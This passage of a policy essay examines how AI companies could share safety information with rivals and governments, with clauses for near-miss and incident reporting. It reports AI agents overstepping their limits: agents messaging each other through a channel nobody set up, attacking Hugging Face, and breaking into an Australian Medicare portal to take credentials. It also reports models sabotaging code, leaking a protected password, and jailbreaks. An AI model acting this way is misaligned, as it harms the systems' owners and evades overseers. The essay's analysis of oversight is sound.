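In 2023 and again in 2024, AI companies promised to "work toward" sharing safety information, without naming anything they would definitely share. A firmer rule must specify what a company hands over, who receives it, how soon, and what the recipients may do with it. These terms depend on the kind of information, because warning a rival about a new attack does a company little harm, but describing a new capability may help the rival build it.

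### What rivals could share

| Information | Who gains most | What the sharer risks | A workable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws and attacks | Companies whose models have the same flaw | Attackers learn the method from a leak | Warn members within a set number of days of confirming that an attack works |
| Threats from users | Companies the same user may try next | Breaching privacy or accusing the wrong person | Share technical signs of the threat and the strength of the evidence |
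| Dangerous capabilities | Companies about to train a similar model | Revealing a lead, or how to catch up | Report that a model has crossed an agreed threshold, but not how |
| Safety methods | Companies with small safety teams | Losing a selling point | Share any method the company cites as evidence of safety |
| Test results | Rivals and customers who want to compare models | Looking worse than a competitor | Report every result from tests chosen in advance |
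| Near misses | Companies that run similar systems | Lawsuits, regulation and bad press | Report every event on a fixed list, even if it did no harm |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and one that works on a company's model may well work on its rivals' models. If six companies find flaws at the same rate and share them all, each learns of five for every one it reports. The main danger is a leak before everyone has fixed the flaw, so a rule should name a security contact at each company and bar publication before a set date. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried something similar. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

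A user who loses an account at one company for trying to design a weapon can open another at a rival. A warning from the first company would help the rival, but a mistaken one could shut an innocent customer out of every leading model. Companies could share network addresses and suspicious patterns of requests, and send corrections through the same channel. Each company that receives a warning should investigate for itself before closing an account.

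Rivals who hear about a dangerous capability learn what to guard against, but they also learn who is ahead, which can make a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues showed with their race model. They learn less if a company reports only that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI revealed much more in November 2026, when it published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text. It proposed perplexity as a shared measure for limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, but didn't say where the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies need a common measure to agree on a limit, but until they agree, they may mostly use the scores to judge how hard they have to race.

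Safety methods can be hard to separate from commercial ones. OpenAI (2025) reported that reasoning models tended to do best when it and Anthropic tested each other's models. These models work through a problem before answering, which also makes them more useful to customers. A company might reasonably want to keep such a method to itself. If the duty to share covers any method a company publicly cites as evidence of safety, the company has to choose between keeping the method secret and taking credit for it.

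Companies can make test results look better by choosing which ones to publish. Agreeing on the tests before anyone knows the results would help prevent this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements. Without them, two companies' results may not be comparable.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* recommends voluntary channels for most near misses and formal reports to authorities for serious incidents. The Forum argues that a very broad legal duty to report would bury important reports among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

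OpenAI had several early warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's charitable mission, gives the sequence:

1. In May, an OpenAI team noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised board. The agents were working on independent tasks in separate test environments. The team didn't understand how much this mattered.
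2. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed security evaluations three days later.
4. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

A warning from OpenAI in May would have given Anthropic and Meta, which had similar incidents, a reason to check their test environments. But a duty to report near misses that a company considers serious wouldn't have produced that warning, because OpenAI's staff didn't consider the messages serious. The duty has to depend on what happened, regardless of how serious the staff thought it was.

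### A vague rule and a checkable one

A vague rule on near misses might read:

> Members will work together to share relevant information about significant safety events in a timely manner, as appropriate.

Every company could sign this, and no company could ever clearly break it. Each member decides what is relevant, significant, timely and appropriate. A checkable version has to be longer:

> 1. A member will send a report to the secretariat if one of its AI agents enters a computer or network without authorisation, or communicates with another agent through a channel that the member did not set up.
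> 2. The member will send the report within 72 hours of any employee noticing the event, whether or not it caused harm. The report will describe what the agent did, how it did so and whether the problem continues.
> 3. The secretariat will remove the member's name and forward the report to all members within 24 hours. Members may use it only to make their systems safer.
> 4. Every three months, each member will state how many such events it recorded, even if the number is zero. An external auditor will compare the statement with the member's records.

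The number in the fourth clause matters because a company that sends no reports may have had no near misses or may have hidden them. If it signs a statement that it had zero, it can later be found to have lied. The secretariat could belong to an existing industry body or a new one. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies were planning a standards authority of their own in September 2026.

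The checkable version has weaknesses too. Its deadline runs from when an employee notices an event, so a company can avoid the duty by not looking. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The rule must therefore also require members to monitor their agents during tests.

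The list also covers only events that someone thought of in advance. It includes agents communicating with each other because OpenAI's agents did so, and the next near miss may look quite different. Members could review the list twice a year and keep a voluntary channel for reporting anything unusual. They would also need to combine similar events into one report, since a test with a thousand agents could otherwise produce a thousand reports, too many for members to read.

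### Keeping results secret: the physicists of 1939 and 1940

A code can keep dangerous information within a small group or release useful information to everybody. Scientists have tried both.

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and was working at Columbia University, realised that if each split released more neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for these neutrons. He warned that the research might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and raised the possibility of not publishing results.

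Both groups had found the neutrons by March. Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay the Columbia papers. The physicists sent them to *Physical Review* with a request to delay publication. The dated submission protected their claim to the discovery, so they had less to lose by waiting.

Joliot-Curie's group published its first result in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month Victor Weisskopf, a physicist working with Szilard, cabled Paris to propose that everyone withhold further results. Physicists in Britain were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. Columbia then let its papers appear, and on 22 April the French group published an estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons.

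Two days later, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The French papers may have helped prompt the letter, but German scientists had discovered fission and could have reached the same conclusion themselves.

Joliot-Curie's refusal shows how fragile an agreement on secrecy is. If one capable group publishes, the secret is out anyway and the groups that kept quiet lose credit for the discovery. A group doesn't have to be reckless or greedy to refuse. Joliot-Curie had little reason to trust the agreement because he had some evidence that the Americans weren't keeping quiet.

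Restraint worked better the following year. In spring 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which made carbon a promising material for a reactor. But in June two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested.

The physicist Gregory Breit had meanwhile been working on a more formal arrangement through the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. Journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee, which advised them whether to delay publication. Authors could keep their original submission dates. The system was voluntary, but physicists who wanted to publish in a leading American journal could no longer easily avoid it. It kept most sensitive American papers on fission out of print.

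Circumstances had also changed. Europe was at war, which made the danger much easier to believe in, and Germany had occupied Paris, so Joliot-Curie's group could no longer publish freely. German physicists later measured carbon incorrectly and chose heavy water for their reactor. Historians disagree about how much the withheld American result contributed to this choice.

The dated submission is probably the most useful part of the arrangement for AI companies. A company that discovers a dangerous technique may want recognition for it, and a trusted third party could record the discovery without publishing it. But no small group of editors can stop an AI company from releasing a technique. The physicists needed journals to reach readers, whereas a company can publish on its own website or put the technique into a product.

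### Releasing results every day: the Bermuda rule

In February 1996, the leaders of the international Human Genome Project met in Bermuda. They agreed that sequencing centres would release stretches of DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably every day, into free public databases, and would publish finished sequences immediately. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had used a similar practice while sequencing a worm's DNA, led the discussion.

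The rule prevented a centre from keeping data private for months while it looked for genes to study or patent. It also let researchers see what others had done and avoid repeating it. Compliance was easy to check, because anyone could look in the database for yesterday's sequence. The main funders in the United States and Britain supported the rule, so a centre that ignored it would have risked losing its grants. Programmes in some other countries were at first less willing to release data so quickly.

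Commercial competition tested the Bermuda rule in May 1998, when Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years and charge subscribers for access to its database. Celera could download the public project's data every day and add them to its own, but the public project couldn't do the same with Celera's data. This free riding was legal because the Bermuda rule allowed anyone to use the data for any purpose.

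The public project kept releasing data daily and sped up its work. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding for the project, and the centres decided to produce a rough draft first and complete it later. The two sides discussed combining their results, but talks broke down in early 2000 over the restrictions Celera wanted on other companies' use of the data. They announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published separate papers in February 2001. Celera had used the public data in its version, and leaders of the public project later argued that Celera couldn't have assembled the genome as well without that data. Celera placed its own sequence in the public database in 2005.

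Secrecy about fission could fail if one group published, but the Bermuda rule could survive a company that took data and gave nothing back. The members wanted everyone to have the sequence, and Celera's downloads didn't prevent that. The rule did help a competitor, which a business would find harder to accept than a publicly funded laboratory would. Celera also gave the public project a reason to speed up, which would be unwelcome if speed were dangerous.

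AI companies could follow the Bermuda rule for information that remains useful even when an adversary has it. A test for dangerous behaviour may qualify, as may a method for making models more honest. Companies need something closer to the physicists' arrangement when they share a working jailbreak or instructions for giving a model a dangerous capability. Some restricted information should later become public. Members might keep a jailbreak private for 30 days while they fix the weakness it exploits, then release a description to everyone.

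### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have so far chosen the closed approach. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information. It covers three categories:

1. Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, or corrupted training data that make a model unsafe.
2. Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them.
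3. Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways.

The agreement started with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They do not include any Chinese developer or xAI, although xAI signed the 2026 White House Accord. A jailbreak that the six have fixed may therefore still work on other companies' models.

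Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from each other only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they may test models, improve their defences, plan for incidents, or create training data that correct a known safety problem. The Forum says it has set up legal and technical systems that protect members' intellectual property and keep their exchanges within competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other.

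Restrictions on how rivals use shared information make sharing safer, but they are hard to enforce. An engineer who learns how a rival's model fails may also learn how the rival built it, and can't forget this when designing the next product. This is another reason to share only a threshold or a working test, when that is enough, instead of a full technical explanation.

The agreement seems to let members share information safely without requiring them to. Its terms are voluntary, and the Forum says it "enables" signatories to share information. A member that received warnings for a year and sent none might not have broken any promise. The Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote in November, eight months after the announcement, that details of how companies had implemented and used the agreement were unclear.

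In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are questions that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum said that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

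This is better evidence than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing, because the companies now have a working channel. But the Forum didn't publish how many reports each member had sent, how quickly they arrived or which flaws they helped to fix. It could publish the number of reports in each category and the median time from discovery to warning without revealing any vulnerabilities, and outsiders could then tell how much the channel was used.

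The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers to join, and to explore sharing with governments. It warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or new reporting obligations. That is probably true, and it is a good reason for members to promise not to use a report against its sender. But it doesn't justify letting companies keep a serious danger among themselves, so the agreement should say that sharing with rivals never replaces a report a company owes to the authorities.

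### Testing each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging information and tested each other's models. Each ran its own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their results in August. They relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning switched on, and compared them with four of its own models:

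| Test | Main result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time; accuracy was still low when they did answer |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to achieve a goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without |

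Some of the individual failures were more informative than the scores and rankings because they gave Anthropic a specific problem to investigate. In one test, Opus 4 had to protect a password. In its reasoning, it identified the user's attempt to trick it, but it then revealed the password anyway.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with a user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, but that there were clear problems. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse, and some answers gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

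OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. The exercise was probably still valuable, since a rival's confirmation is harder to dismiss than an internal warning. OpenAI also valued tests that it might not have designed itself, including those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

The comparisons need caution. Human testers had developed some of OpenAI's prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude, which could have weaknesses that those prompts didn't reveal. Automatic graders also made mistakes, and after OpenAI allowed for these mistakes in one jailbreak test, Claude performed about as well as o3. A rule that required a single published ranking from such tests would encourage companies to argue about the ranking instead of fixing the flaws.

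Testing only released models limited the companies' commercial risk. But the results arrived late. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the findings about its older models. A stronger rule could require each company to allow at least one rival's tests on every major model before release. An independent evaluator could run the tests, so the rival would see the results without getting access to the model.

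Anthropic called the 2025 exchange a pilot on its *Alignment Science Blog*, but the companies do not appear to have published a second mutual round. Some one-sided testing has continued. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found cases in which frontier models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code or assisted fraud. The researchers included staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. Researchers can often test a rival's public models without its agreement, but a mutual exchange adds relaxed safeguards, a chance to correct errors and an expectation that both companies will publish unflattering results. A code could preserve these benefits by setting a date for the next round before the current one ends.

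### Sharing information about copied models

Members also began using the Forum to deal with competitors outside it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a cheaper one, on another model's answers. It is adversarial when the developer breaks the original company's terms of service to get those answers.

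There is a reasonable safety argument for this cooperation. A copied model may acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Signs of distillation, such as groups of accounts sending very large numbers of similar requests, may also help companies detect other kinds of abuse. Distillation arguably fits the agreement's category of threats, depending on how broadly one interprets unauthorised access.

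The commercial motive is even clearer, and it would give the companies a reason to stop a copy even if it were perfectly safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that US authorities estimate adversarial distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in revenue each year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the cooperation as a defence of the companies' commercial edge while cheaper Chinese models reduce their pricing power.

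The exchange probably serves both purposes, but protecting revenue may explain why it happened so readily. A company benefits when its rivals help catch somebody copying its models, whereas reporting a near miss mainly benefits the rivals and may embarrass the company. Cooperation against distillation is therefore weak evidence that these companies would share information that reflects badly on them.

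Sharing reports of distillation could also weaken the Forum's claim to be a safety body. If most reports concerned copying, members could call the channel a success while sharing little about dangerous failures. A code could put distillation reports under a separate heading, require them to be counted separately, and limit them to technical signs of copying. Members could still protect their models, and outsiders could see how much of the work concerned safety.

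### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most generous sharing rule that any leading AI company has written. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it was concerned that the final stage of developing AGI might become a race without time for precautions.

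This reverses the usual incentive, because a close rival that has promised to help no longer needs to win. If the leader believes the promise, it can spend more time on safety.

The promise has a number, a period and a definition of AGI, so it is more specific than most commitments in the field. But OpenAI still decides whether another project shares its values, how likely that project is to succeed and whether it is ahead. A company that believes it is in the lead never has to act on the promise, and in a close race several companies may believe this. The charter also says OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case. It doesn't say whether assistance means staff, computing power, research or all three.

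The promise survived OpenAI's change of corporate structure in October 2025, at least formally. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. The attorneys general could take legal action if OpenAI disregarded its agreements with them. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

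In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that didn't repeat the promise, as Euronews (2026) noted. Instead, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The original charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

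OpenAI has therefore neither clearly withdrawn the promise nor shown how it would work. Its more recent proposals depend on what everyone does. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposed limits on the capability of superintelligence relative to people. Constantin reports that OpenAI argues the rules must be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. In 2018, OpenAI had said it was willing to be left behind if the leader was careful enough.

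OpenAI could make the old promise more credible by naming an independent panel to judge whether another project had met the conditions, and by stating in advance what it would hand over. It could also ask other companies to make the same promise, which would give a rival some protection if OpenAI turned out to be the leader. The panel would then need evidence from all the companies about how close they were.

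## Writing the rules on dealing openly with policymakers

Officials depend on AI developers for information even more than rivals do. A rival runs similar models and can often guess what might go wrong with them. But a health department may learn that an AI agent has been in its computers only if its own staff detect it or the developer admits it.

A code could deal with this by requiring developers to report incidents within a fixed time, let government testers examine models before release, disclose test results that bear on public safety, take the same positions in private lobbying as in public, and protect staff who raise concerns. The 2026 White House Accord contains no such duties to officials. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding for themselves at the end of November 2026 how, when and what to report after an AI system got out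 of control.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, generally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and repairing its damage.

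One event can call for all three. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the developer has to stop the agent and help the hospital fix the security hole (response), notify the authorities (reporting), and warn other developers how the agent got out (sharing). These tasks need separate clauses because they involve different recipients and deadlines. The hospital needs to know at once, even if nobody can yet explain what happened, but a rival may have little use for a warning without the technical details.

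The Forum points out that requiring reports doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on them. It wants rules to define reportable incidents precisely, using concrete thresholds or types of harm, and to set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Five weeks after it published this advice, an incident occurred that a rule based on harm might have missed.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

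Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was using internally without its full safeguards. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

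OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed earlier training and tests, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company reported a "security vulnerability" to an email address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

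Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A company in that position can often stay silent without being caught, so a rule should punish silence much more heavily than a late report.

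### What a reporting rule would have required

A checkable duty to report might read:

> (1) A member will notify the government of each affected country within 72 hours of any employee noticing that one of its AI systems has entered a computer system without authorisation, whether or not it caused harm. If nobody reads an automated alert within seven days, it counts as noticed. (2) The member will send the notice to a contact that the government has named, and keep trying until an official acknowledges it. (3) The notice will state what the AI system did, when, and whether its access continues, and will mark anything the member has not confirmed. (4) The member will send a full report within 30 days of the notice's due date, and correct any mistake within 72 hours of finding it.

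An auditor could check this by comparing the times in the company's internal records with the government's acknowledgement. In the Medicare case it would have worked as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | No notice yet, but an alert left unread until 26 June would have made one due by 29 June |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | The 72 hours start, at the latest |
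| 15 August | Australia has heard nothing | First notice due |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox | A message to the named contact, 26 days earlier |
| 11 September | Services Australia opens the email | OpenAI should have kept trying until somebody replied |
| 14 September | Services Australia starts checking the vulnerability | Full report due |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an account that differs from its email | Correction due within 72 hours of finding any mistake |

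The two accounts differ on credentials, the passwords or keys that give access to a system. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This is a good reason for a two-stage report. The Forum is right that a hurried report may contain mistakes, but OpenAI's first account seems to have contained one even after a four-week wait. Officials can cope with an error in a first notice if they know which parts are uncertain and the company has to correct it.

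The deadline would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, and as far as the published documents show, nobody at the company noticed the breach for the first 54. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would still have left a gap of 57 days. To shorten it further, the company would have needed to monitor its agents while they worked. Searching the records afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

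Existing laws would probably not have required a report. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or are linked to a catastrophic risk, and the reports go to a California agency. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also sets deadlines. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that those deadlines did not apply to another OpenAI incident, which involved a German wiki.

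In mid-September, OpenAI started publishing incidents under its own disclosure framework, beginning with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This is a real improvement over publishing nothing, and probably the closest any company has come to a regular public incident report, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

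### Australia's response

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which Australia's government commissioned in September, comes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. A code of conduct for developers can't fix the government's procedures, but a government that wants notices within 72 hours can at least name an official to receive them.

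On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering a criminal offence for a company that develops a model that causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

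None of this is law yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and that the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The published recommendations don't specify a deadline. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not directly answer. Anyone drafting the bill should be able to answer that question, and a table like the one above is a simple way to do so.

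The review also recommends exploring protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules let authorities use what a company volunteers about a cyber incident only for certain purposes, which largely exclude regulatory action against it. Such protection would partly address the Forum's worry that companies will share less if they fear penalties. It should cover the contents of a prompt report but not the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it first.

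### Access for government testers before release

Government access to unreleased models is mostly voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary review scheme for certain frontier models.

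Both companies have asked for more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

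A company could satisfy a vague promise of "early access" by handing over an unfinished model two days before launch. A stronger clause would fix the version and the time:

> At least 30 days before releasing a model more capable than any it has released, a member will give the named government institute access to the version it intends to release, and to a copy with its safeguards reduced. If the member later changes the model in a way that improves its results on the agreed tests, it will tell the institute before release. The institute may publish the dates of access and state whether access was complete.

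The institute can verify each part of this clause from its own records. The clause is useful even if the institute can't block a release, because a public statement that a company gave incomplete access could embarrass the company and alert its customers. But a 30-day wait puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't wait too, so the duty should start for all members on the same date.

The clause would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. A model can cause harm before release if its developer gives it tools and a live internet connection. The duty therefore needs a second trigger, such as when a company first lets a new model act on the open internet during training or tests. Government testers couldn't examine every experimental version, but they could examine the barriers meant to contain them.

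### Disclosing test results that bear on public safety

Frontier developers usually publish a report with each major model, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Because these are summaries, a company chooses which experiments to describe, and officials may not know that a worrying result is missing.

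Officials also have to be able to see results that would be dangerous to publish. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the full answers shouldn't appear on a website, but somebody outside the company should read them. A code could require two versions:

> A member will keep a register of every test it starts in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, including tests it abandons. It will give the named institute the register and full results before it releases a model. If a result crosses an agreed danger threshold, the member will inform the institute within seven days, whether or not it plans to release the model. When it releases the model, it will publish the results, list each omission and give the reason.

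The register makes selective reporting harder because a company has to record a test before it knows the result. An auditor could compare the register with the computing jobs that the company ran. Some tests would still go unrecorded, since an engineer can ask a model a few dangerous questions without calling it a test. But a large evaluation that took days and involved dozens of people would be hard to hide.

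Seven days is longer than the deadline for an incident because a test result needs checking and no outsider has been harmed yet. The clause also covers models that a company decides not to release. Otherwise officials would learn least about a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell, even though someone might steal it or the company might continue to use it internally.

### Taking the same position in private as in public

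A company can honestly oppose a law. When Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, people who disagreed at least knew its position. A duty of consistency would target companies that call for strong rules in public and ask for weaker ones in private.

OpenAI's record in 2023 is an early example. In May, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In June, Time reported, citing European Commission documents, that OpenAI had lobbied officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman was talking about more powerful models. But someone who knew only about the testimony would have had a misleading idea of what the company was asking for.

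Anthropic's case is more recent and easier to compare point by point. Amodei published his call for binding rules in June 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

| Subject | Amodei's essay, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
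| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators need no licence |
| When the government can block a model | When outside assessment leads it to find unacceptable risks | When it shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois | The bill would override some state laws |

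The first difference is hard to reconcile with the essay, unless the draft had some other way to authorise evaluators. The second is more debatable. A court could provide the protection Amodei had asked for against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but "imminent catastrophic" is a much higher bar than "unacceptable". On the third, supporting state laws until a federal law replaces them is coherent if the federal law is at least as strong. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

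A draft bill may include concessions a company made to win votes, so it isn't proof of what Anthropic really wants. But the public could make this comparison only because someone leaked the text.

Campaign money is another way to influence laws. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework over state AI laws and has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

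Brockman's donation was personal, so a rule covering only the company's statements and spending would not apply to it. OpenAI has urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026). A national framework could be strict or weak, so OpenAI and Brockman, its president, could both sincerely support one but mean different things by it.

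US law already requires companies to report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support those bills or what changes they want. A code could fill this gap:

> A member will publish any draft bill, amendment or written position on AI safety law within 30 days of giving it to a legislator or official. Every three months it will list the AI bills it lobbied on, its position on each, and its payments to trade associations and political groups that campaign on AI law. The list will include donations to these groups by its directors and senior executives.

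Officials who receive the documents could check whether the company had published them, and reporters could request copies under freedom of information laws where these apply. Companies would object that negotiation needs some privacy. The 30-day delay allows some, and the clause doesn't cover conversations, which nobody could verify anyway. Lobbyists could make their important requests by telephone, so the clause would miss those, although specific legal wording usually has to be written down at some point.

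OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Their comments on the 2027 bill, especially on deadlines and on which incidents count, will be a useful test of that support, because a company could welcome the duty in general and still lobby for a definition that excludes almost every incident.

### Protecting staff who raise concerns

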